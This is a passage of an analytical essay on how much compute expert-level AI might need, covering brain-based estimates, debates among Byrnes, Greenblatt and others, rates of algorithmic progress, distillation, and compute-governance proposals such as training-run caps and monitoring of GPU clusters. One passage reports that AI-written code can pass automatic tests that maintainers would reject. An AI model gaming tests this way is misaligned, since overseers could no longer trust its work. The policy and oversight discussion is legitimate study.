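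Nobody has written down the brain's full set of goals, so it's hard to say how much they help, but they can't easily explain the whole gap between how much data people and machines need. Patel points out that a model's initial training should make up for anything that evolution supplied, yet models still learn slowly after that training. Better goals in childhood might produce a faster learner, but they would have to improve how it learns, not just what it knows.

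How much compute a builder needs for all this depends on whether the builder must search blindly. Suppose there are a million possible combinations of learning rule and goals, and testing each takes a full lifetime of computing, 1e24 FLOP. Testing them all would take a thousand GPUs about 32,000 years. If tests on learners a thousandth of the size were good enough, it would take 32 years. If someone instead worked out the right design by studying brains, that might take almost no computing.

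Byrnes expects people to design the learner themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write before training a program, and a person's lifetime to the training. On this view, evolution's 1e41 FLOP is a reason to doubt that researchers will easily find the right code, but once somebody has found it, others can copy it without using that much compute.

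### What an expert gets from other people

Culture also supplies the results of a long search, mostly in words. Mathematicians took about two thousand years to get from Greek geometry to calculus, which a good student now learns in a year. Good notation shortens the work further. In 1865, James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in twenty equations. Oliver Heaviside later rewrote the core of it as the four that physics students learn today.

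This inheritance took an enormous amount of thinking to produce. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had lived a full lifetime and done 1e24 FLOP of computation, the total would be 1e35 FLOP, which would take a thousand GPUs 3 billion years. Many people died young and few made discoveries, so science needed far less than this. But even the lifetimes of 10 million scientists add up to 1e31 FLOP, or about 300,000 years on the same GPUs.

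Without this inheritance, people with normal brains achieve much less. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They tried to live on a fern called nardoo, but they didn't prepare it the way the local Yandruwandha people did to make it safe to eat in quantity. They grew weaker however much they ate, and both died. John King, another member of the party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

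Whole groups can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors badly needed kayaks and bows, and their brains were no different from their grandparents', but they no longer knew how to make either. They went without them for about forty years, until visitors from Baffin Island taught them to make both again.

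Esther Herrmann and colleagues found signs of the same dependence in young children. In a 2007 study, they gave a long set of tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but were about twice as successful at tasks that involved learning from others or understanding what others wanted. Much of what makes people clever may therefore be an ability to learn what other people already know.

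The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan shows what a brilliant person can do with only a little of this inheritance. As a teenager in southern India, he worked largely alone from a book that listed about 5,000 results with hardly any proofs. He made discoveries that astonished mathematicians in Cambridge, but his collaborator G. H. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India repeated what others had found.

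These cases change what the brain is evidence for. Byrnes's claim that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets without outside help is true of humanity as a whole. But those inventions took billions of brains, and people had lived for roughly 300,000 years before some of them took up farming about 12,000 years ago. There is no evidence that a single brain could do this alone. An expert's abilities are evidence of what a brain can do with books and colleagues to learn from.

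In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope discusses a similar mistake in forecasts about AI. Some people argue that evolution built a new kind of learner into humans, which then improved far faster than evolution could, and that training will do the same to AI. Pope rejects the comparison. If most of civilisation's growth came from people passing on what they had learned, that growth is poor evidence for a sudden jump in the ability of individual brains.

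An AI builder, though, can train a program on the same textbooks that a student reads. The earlier estimates of how many words a person takes in already include those books. The builder's budget doesn't need to include the work of discovering what they describe, because other people have already done it.

Some expertise isn't written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Each needed help from people who had already built one, and often neither side knew exactly which detail made the difference. Harriet Zuckerman found in 1977 that more than half of American Nobel laureates in science had worked under an older laureate. This must be partly because the best students get into the best laboratories, but many laureates said they had learned how to choose problems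 and judge results by watching their teachers.

A program could learn from colleagues too, by talking to them and watching them work. That would take time and cooperation, but not much extra compute. A modest cluster and a copy of the internet would then not be enough to make an expert.

### Practice that no one has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) disputes the idea that AI systems could improve themselves inside a data centre until they were better than people at everything. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that most of the data AI would need for practice doesn't exist. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because a learner can't learn anything without examples.

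Reed thinks programming is an unusual case because the text is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. He compares training a language model on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. One of his examples is the board game Dominion, which Anthropic's model Claude can write convincing advice about but isn't very good at playing. Similarly, a model can be trained on every biography of a president without learning how to win an election.

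Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. An AI that improved itself using laboratory tests might get better only at those tests. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written code that passed an automatic test. Business is also hard to simulate because nobody knows what customers will buy until someone offers it to them. He concludes that AI will have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the real world.

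Evidence from human experts supports part of this argument. People become reliable experts only where they get regular and fairly clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, agreed on this in 2009. Firefighters and chess players often develop good judgement, while people who pick stocks or predict distant political events mostly do not, however many years they spend at it. There is no reason to expect a machine to develop good judgement without such feedback either.

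But the missing data are less of an obstacle to people than Reed's argument suggests. A trainee surgeon learns without a recording of every movement that earlier surgeons made. She reads, watches, and then makes her own data by operating under supervision. American trainees in general surgery must take part in at least 850 major operations, usually over five years. A program with the same sample efficiency would still need practice, but it could train in the same way. No hospital could train a program that needed a million operations.

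People also apply skills from one activity to another. No new president has practised the job before, so each relies on skills learned in other jobs. Reed, for example, spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and his plans usually fail within minutes. Yet he can adapt during the game and learn from each defeat. He would surely improve after ten games, while a typical AI training method might need thousands.

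Reed anticipates the reply that an AI could leave the data centre already superb at learning on the job. He asks how researchers could develop that ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is a fair question about how to find the right learning method, but it is a weaker objection once researchers have the method, since a child also begins without any experience of adult work.

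The more lasting difficulty is that some experience takes a fixed amount of time. A thousand GPUs might run through thirty years of reading and thinking in a month, but they can't make a patient recover faster or a crop grow sooner. Copies of the program could work in many places at once and share what they learned, if their experience can be merged, but they would still have to wait for each result. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, a modest cluster might supply nearly all the practice an expert needs. In medicine or farming, most of the practice would have to happen in hospitals and fields, at the same speed as it does for people.

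## Whether researchers are likely to find such a program

The brain shows that a compact learner can exist, but not how long people will take to build one. Birds showed that things heavier than air can fly, but people watched them for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can produce energy, yet after more than seventy years of work no fusion power station supplies electricity. A forecast for AI therefore needs evidence about the search, such as who is working on the problem, what they have tried and how fast methods are improving.

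### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that human intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm that language models lack and nobody has discovered. He thinks AI companies make up for lacking it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what each layer of the cortex does, but the theories contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations. He points out that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build something that could do whatever the cortex does.

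He infers that the algorithm is fairly simple because its design fits in the genome and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the 60 MB of DNA that natural selection seems to have preserved holds as much data as about 1.5 million lines of computer code. One commenter estimates that the part that codes for the brain is only 1 MB, or about 25,000 lines, but adds that people might still take a long time to work out what it does.

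Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he says nobody knows. He notes that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in the five years from 2018. He expects most of the difficulty to come before the new method does anything impressive. After that, he thinks it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

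He expects researchers to train the program on about ten data-centre GPUs in a couple of weeks. This roughly fits his other figure of 2e22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which would take ten GPUs 23 days at full speed. A single RTX 4090 would need more than seven years at its ordinary speed, or perhaps one or two with low-precision arithmetic, so his remark that one gaming card might take "many months" looks optimistic.

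### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that somebody would probably have found a much better method already if it existed, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a newly shaped baseball bat that players took up in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that has gone unproven since 1859 and carries a million-dollar prize. A proof might turn out to be short and elegant even though nobody has found it in all that time.

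The suitcase and the bat are poor comparisons because few people were trying to improve either. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, but it shows only that many clever people can miss a good idea, not that such an idea exists.

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* suggests another reason why the discovery might still lie ahead, which is that researchers have only recently been able to run many experiments that use as much computation as a human lifetime. The commenter puts that amount at 3e23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. Similarly, researchers knew how to train neural networks in the 1980s, but the results became impressive only when hardware was fast enough. The commenter still gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if progress in language models stalls.

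This explanation works less well for Byrnes's own numbers. At the commenter's prices, a run of 2e22 FLOP costs about $13,000, and OpenAI could have made about fifteen such runs with the compute it used for GPT-3 in 2020. The less compute the undiscovered program needs, the longer people have had the means to find it. Someone who believes that a program needing very little compute exists therefore has to believe that the idea behind it is very hard to think of.

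Researchers have also tried for decades to borrow ideas from the brain. Branwen complains that no brain-inspired learning rule has clearly beaten backpropagation, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes this part of a broader argument. If brains used a far better method, he would expect AI to improve as engineers copied them in more detail. Neuroscientists have mapped entire nervous systems with no effect on the leading AI models. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017, and it was still a relevant standard of comparison seven years later. Branwen quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

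A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform only about as well as the Transformer, which suggests that design matters less than scale. The commenter also cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks AI researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets without recognising them. However, the Transformer and these newer designs all learn by the same general method, adjusting parameters to predict text. Their similar results could reflect the limit of that method, and other kinds of learning could still do better.

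Byrnes responds that none of the failed imitations was complete. Another commenter compares the problem to copying a steam engine piece by piece. The copy may do nothing until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the original through a series of cruder machines that worked. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any failed copy could be missing a part.

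Evolution gives some reason to expect earlier signs of such a program. It improves animals in small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared. A commenter imagines about 20 innovations, each of which might be hard to find and would make an AI somewhat smarter. Byrnes replies that a program with only some of them would do nothing that language models can't already do. Both could be right, because a program that learned like a mouse would be useless for writing reports but might control a robot unusually well. Byrnes thinks an early version might be profitable in robotics.

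### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that Byrnes has spent the most effort answering. Greenblatt grants that a new kind of AI could appear, though he doesn't think a brain-like one is the most likely. His main disagreement is that he expects researchers to find an inefficient version first, perhaps one that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Companies with enormous clusters could use it long before anyone made it efficient. He expects somebody to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before somebody else trains a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

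He also doubts that an idea will be quick to work out just because it is simple. He says the essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to develop them.

Byrnes compared the new AI to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch and needed little extra work to go from playing like a good human to playing far better. Greenblatt points out that Go and chess programs took years to pass through the human range. Even within one training run, he estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero-style programs by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human Go ability. If a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and the world's best is 4.5, going from the first level to the second takes 4 to 18 times the compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the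 best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 120 times the compute.

If Greenblatt's slower rate applied, a program that matched a competent professional after a month on ten GPUs would need about 1,200 GPUs to reach the top of its field in a month.

Their other disagreement is about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers would combine an early version of the new method with a language model's training on human text, and so get useful results sooner and more gradually. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand. He thinks a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that people learn a lot from what others say and do, and that developers need only find some way to use the data.

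Greenblatt's argument is stronger on one point: companies already own the text, the chips and the trained models, and they would have every reason to try combining these with the new method. A small group could overtake everyone, as Byrnes pictures, only if all such combinations failed or the group kept its method secret. Greenblatt doesn't dispute that the program might eventually run and train on little hardware, but he expects a version that uses more hardware to come first.

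### Whether language models get there first

Large language models might reach expert level without any new algorithm. In June 2025, Byrnes said they would never reach superintelligence, whatever companies added to them. As of October 2026, nobody has reported a language model passing his practical test, which is to build a billion-dollar business without human help.

He restates the limit in a comment under his *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He thinks people can keep working something out over a long period in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He admits he finds this hard to turn into predictions. He is confident that language models will not invent science centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy, but that forecast is too distant to help anyone judge his theory soon.

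Language models' 2026 results on open research problems in mathematics challenge Byrnes's view more strongly. One concerned the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could understand that solution quickly using ideas they already had, whereas number theory took about 200 years to develop into the Langlands program, an extensive set of connections between different parts of mathematics. AlphaZero developed a comparable amount of new knowledge about Go and chess in runs of about 72 hours, and he sees no language model doing anything like that for mathematics.

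This is a high standard, because almost no human expert builds a field alone either. A program that solved open problems by recombining known ideas would match what most good mathematicians do. Byrnes's distinction may mark a real limit on language models, but they could still reach expert level in many subjects. His 2025 prediction that they would remain everyday research aids, like programming tools and search engines, now looks much less likely to hold than his prediction about running a company.

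Byrnes bases the limit on where language models get their abilities. In the main stage of training, a model learns something from every word of text it imitates. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether its answer was right. He estimates that even if half of all training compute went to reinforcement learning, that half might supply just 0.01% of the information. He concludes that the models mostly reuse what people already know.

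Several readers object that some information is more valuable than other information. Knowing which pastry a Norwegian bakery is famous for adds little to a model's reasoning ability, while a better strategy for choosing its next step could improve everything it does. One reader notes that a complete program for reinforcement learning fits in 500 lines of code. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning makes an important difference, so we can't tell from the 0.01% figure how far reinforcement learning will take language models.

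Byrnes's other limit is about learning on the job. Companies normally fix a model's parameters before release, so it doesn't permanently learn from its work as an employee does. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitating people can't give a program this ability. A reader answers that he defines continual learning too narrowly, since a system that keeps acquiring knowledge by any means is still learning. The reader cites a method, published by the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2026, that quickly turns a document into an update to a model's parameters. Such methods weaken the claim that language models can't absorb new material, but learning a profession takes more than absorbing documents, so it also remains unclear whether this limit holds.

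### Predicting dates from biology

In his 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, Yudkowsky objects to using measurements of the brain to predict when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers use resources in different ways. The brain runs on 20 watts, but that was no reason to predict AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts. How much compute AGI takes also depends on what its builders know, and we can't tell from measurements of the brain how fast they will learn it.

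His main target was Cotra's report, which put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander reviewed that forecast and its critics in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He reads Yudkowsky as predicting that some new method would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, and he finds that no such shift has occurred. Progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres and steady improvements. The main surprise came in about 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, and the length of the tasks that models could complete started rising faster. Alexander doesn't think this change was big enough to count as a new paradigm, though others disagree.

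Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because either existing methods would succeed early or people would have decades to find better ones. Alexander calls this reasoning "basically on the mark" and thinks existing methods are succeeding early. He also writes that nobody has yet built AGI, so this is a judgement about where things are heading.

Alexander traces Cotra's error mainly to algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's measurements suggest that they become three times as efficient. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half about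 every 16 months. She assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower. Alexander says that later research found the opposite, because hard tasks leave researchers more room for improvement than easy ones.

In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into an updated version of Cotra's model. Effective compute, which combines spending, hardware and algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. With the higher figure, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

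If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a biological estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date by only about three years. The same error matters much more to someone with a fixed cluster, who would need 1,000 times as many GPUs. So even if Alexander is right that Cotra's anchors worked well enough for predicting dates, that is not good evidence that they predict how small an expert-level program can be.

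### How fast algorithms improve

The factor of 3 has a complicated basis. After Greenblatt's objections, Byrnes examined what had improved since 2018 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He says he wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models, but his breakdown explains why estimates that look alike can measure different things.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Byrnes, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, thinks most of this improvement comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more as models grow. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times as much compute, relative to the older design, on a 2025-sized model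 as on a 2018-sized one. Epoch's method would count that as a tenfold improvement between those years even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

Improvements of this kind help least on small training runs, which are the ones that matter for a modest cluster.

Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the current rate of improvement was about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would give a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the chips may spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers may then restore their efficiency. That work only lets the company use compute it has already counted. Some readers reply that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not for the whole period.

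Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm alone has improved less than tenfold since the Transformer. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5 for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 9 over about eight years, or roughly 30% a year. His earlier estimate was between 3 and 5, but critics persuaded him to raise it. One of them lists more than a dozen further techniques in recent Chinese models, so the true figure could be higher than 9.

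Cotra's 30% was therefore close to Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms in the narrow sense. That doesn't make her forecast right, because it needed the broad sense, which includes better data and anything else that reduces the compute for a given ability. But the narrow figure is the relevant one for whether a better learning rule will bring expert-level training within reach of a small cluster, and progress at that rate is slow.

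A cheap imitation of GPT-2 shows how the parts combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, later wrote nanochat, a program that trains a model of similar ability for $73 in three hours on eight GPUs. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might divide up:

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
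| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9 times a year. Better learning algorithms alone account for about 1.26 times a year. The split between causes is a guess, but the total saving is a real result. The largest part comes from the choice of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from a collection chosen for its educational value.

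Epoch has given a higher central estimate, a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, estimated in late 2025 that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can often train on the leader's output.

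At these rates, the number of years needed to close the 500-fold gap between Grok 4's training compute and Cotra's lifetime anchor is the logarithm of 500 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3 | 24 |
| nanochat against GPT-2, without hardware | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 5.7 |
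| Amodei | 4 | 4.5 |
| Epoch, central figure | 6 | 3.5 |
| Scher, catching up | 16 to 60 | 2.2 to 1.5 |

These times assume that the chosen rate stays constant, that savings found on large models carry over to runs 500 times smaller, and that no limit stops the savings first, such as the one in the Chinchilla formula on how far size can replace data. More importantly, closing the gap would only match Grok 4, not a human expert. The years needed to bring an expert-level program within reach of a modest cluster can be counted only from when somebody has such a program of any size. If the first one took 1e28 FLOP to train, the gap would be 10,000-fold, and closing it would take 8.4 years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, or 5.1 years if it fell 6-fold.

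Byrnes also uses the slow narrow figure to compare two views of AI research. On the first, which he associates with Christiano, researchers soon get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. On the second, thousands of person-years of small improvements add up to enormous efficiency gains. He thinks the history of language models favours the first view. If so, researchers who found a new learning method might make it efficient quickly, as he predicts, instead of spending years at Greenblatt's intermediate stage. He calls this weak evidence, and it comes from a single method. It also doesn't help researchers find the new method.

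### Small models that match large ones

Small models now regularly match large ones from a year or two earlier. This is only limited evidence that expert-level training is coming to require little compute, because many of these small models got their ability from a larger model, though some learned without such help.

The Tiny Recursive Model, described in 2025 by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, is an example of the first kind. It has 7 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3, in a network of only two layers. The network produces an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. It solved 45% of the first version and 8% of the harder second version, ahead of several leading language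 models of the time. Training for these puzzles took about three days on four data-centre GPUs, or at most 1e21 FLOP.

Large models have since scored much higher, and the tiny model can only solve grid puzzles. It also trained on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles, in about a thousand altered versions of each, whereas a person would be seeing those puzzles for the first time. The result shows that repeated revision can make up for a great deal of size on a narrow task, but it provides little evidence about work that requires broad knowledge.

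Even nanochat relied partly on another language model. The people who assembled its training text used a model with 70 billion parameters to grade sample pages for educational value, then used the grades to train a filter for the rest. The $73 doesn't include the cost of training the 70-billion-parameter model.

Other small models learn directly from a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much this helps. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on examples produced mostly by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The resulting model scored 73% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. When DeepSeek instead gave the same starting model extensive reinforcement learning, without examples from a larger model, it scored 47%.

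The student model had also taken a lot of compute to train before it learned from its teacher. Alibaba had trained its family of models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for this one comes to about 3.5e24 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand GPUs working at 40% of full speed would need about 100 days for that. A patient builder could do it on a modest cluster, but DeepSeek's final step needed little compute only because other training had already produced most of the result.

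Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of another figure that Gundlach and colleagues reported, a threefold yearly fall in the cost of *running* a model of fixed quality. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that distillation should give only a one-time improvement, when people first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep getting better. If a newer teacher can bring a 40-billion-parameter student to a level that once took 100 billion parameters, the cost of running a model at that level falls again, even if the distillation method hasn't changed.

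Through this process, ordinary hardware can soon run strong models. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open models able to run on one high-end gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on standard tests. The real delay may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on such tests. If the pattern held for expert-level models, a person with one card might be able to run a model close to that level about a year after a company first trained one on an enormous cluster.

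## What a small budget would change for regulation and security

Governments can find large data centres, which hold many thousands of expensive chips and can draw as much electricity as a city, but they can't easily find a gaming PC that somebody is using for AI. This is the main reason people argue about how much compute expert-level AI needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes writes that if one gaming card is roughly enough, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" without something like totalitarian surveillance. He adds that the same would be true if a card were far more than enough. The million-fold gap between his upper bound and Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer therefore doesn't matter for policy.

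### Limits on training compute

Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 1e25 FLOP to train, and its developer must then assess and try to reduce serious dangers. California's SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 1e26 FLOP to train, counting later fine-tuning. Neither law limits the size of a training run.

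Other people want a hard limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would use licences, export controls or restrictions on the chips themselves to stop runs above a critical size. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its Technical Governance Team wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs above 1e22. *Taking control* (2023) had already suggested the 1e24 limit.

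The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in a monitored building. The H100 is a data-centre GPU from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table compares each limit with the lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP and shows how long a run of that size would take on 16 H100s at full speed.

| Rule | FLOP | Compared with 1e24 | Time on 16 H100s |
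|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 | 100 times as much | 200 years |
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | 10 times as much | 20 years |
| MIRI's ban | 1e24 | the same | 2 years |
| MIRI's ban on further training of existing models | 1e23 | a tenth | 10 weeks |
| MIRI's approval threshold | 1e22 | a hundredth | 1 week |

On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, a training run that used as much compute as a human upbringing would fall far below both legal thresholds and right at MIRI's limit. MIRI based that limit on existing models, not on the brain. It chose a figure a little below the compute behind strong open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4e24 FLOP, partly because algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting what a model can do would be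 preferable, but developers can find that out only after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate a run's FLOP in advance. It also says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, and that adopting MIRI's limit would be a gamble.

Byrnes predicts a run of about 2e22 FLOP on ten GPUs. Under this treaty, the developer would legally need approval for that run, and inspectors would refuse any method that wasn't on their list of permitted techniques. But the owner wouldn't have to declare as few as ten GPUs, so the inspectors might never learn of the run.

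### If only running takes little compute

Suppose training an expert-level program takes an enormous cluster but running it takes one gaming graphics card. Regulators could then watch the few companies able to train such a program, much as they do now. This would work until the first one existed, because anyone with a copy of its parameters could then run it at home.

Copying the program might not take long. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for a home connection, a 10 GB program takes 13 minutes to download and a 100 GB program a little over two hours. A program with one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take three months, and a thief would then need more than a thousand GPUs to hold it. How useful a stolen copy would be therefore depends on how much memory the program needs, which Byrnes and Cannell dispute.

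Keeping the parameters secure would matter a great deal in this case, because governments can't recall a program once it has spread. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because developers have already released many of them openly. They argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. If one already existed, governments would also have to control what people ran on their chips, which would take much more invasive monitoring. Good security wouldn't be enough by itself. If distillation keeps working as well as it has, competitors could train a small program of similar ability without stealing anything.

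### If training takes little compute too

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once somebody develops the new method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Governments would be only slightly better off if they knew where all the giant data centres were and what code they ran.

The ratio of training compute to running compute determines how many groups a government has to watch. If the ratio is as high as Karnofsky estimated, a government can concentrate on a few companies and on how well they guard their parameters. If it is as low as a person's, guarding the parameters achieves little, because other people can train their own program. Byrnes, however, wrote in 2023 that working out why the ratio is so much lower for brains than for language models isn't particularly important for governance.

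Steady progress in algorithms could eventually have the same effect without any new kind of AI. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal 48 to 160 PCs. At that rate of progress, a single PC could match the whole cluster after three and a half to four and a half years. One good idea could shorten that, since by one estimate the Transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

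### If nobody knows the method yet

Limits on large training runs can still work as long as no one has discovered the efficient method. How long they work depends on research, and researchers can test new ideas on small computers.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that a long pause would have to cover research as well as training. He thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 1e24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would delay this by only about a decade. Algorithms improve even faster, mostly through small experiments and published ideas. Barnett thinks stopping that progress would take an "unprecedented global monitoring apparatus", and plausibly a worldwide police state,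 so he opposes an indefinite pause.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning and conclude that governments should restrict the research. They point out that people learn from far less data than today's AI does, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. Their proposed treaty would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much less expensive to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chip designs, and this would slow the fall in prices that Barnett relies on. Governments could add brain-inspired AI to the restricted research if it seemed likely to succeed.

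By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI as it is now. That is few enough for governments to interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But the idea that would make human-level intelligence possible on a small budget might come from someone outside that group, such as a neuroscientist or a student.

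Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who play with toy models and post the results online, so he considers discussing it a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers he considers most dangerous, who can present their replacement for language models as a safer kind of AI.

Scher and colleagues mention two American precedents for restricting knowledge. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. Export rules restricted encryption until 1996. The nuclear rules were easier to enforce because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that few people can get. Encryption needs only a computer, and Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread around the world within a few years of its release in 1991. An AI that anyone could train on ten GPUs would be much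 more like encryption than a bomb.

### Would the largest clusters stay ahead?

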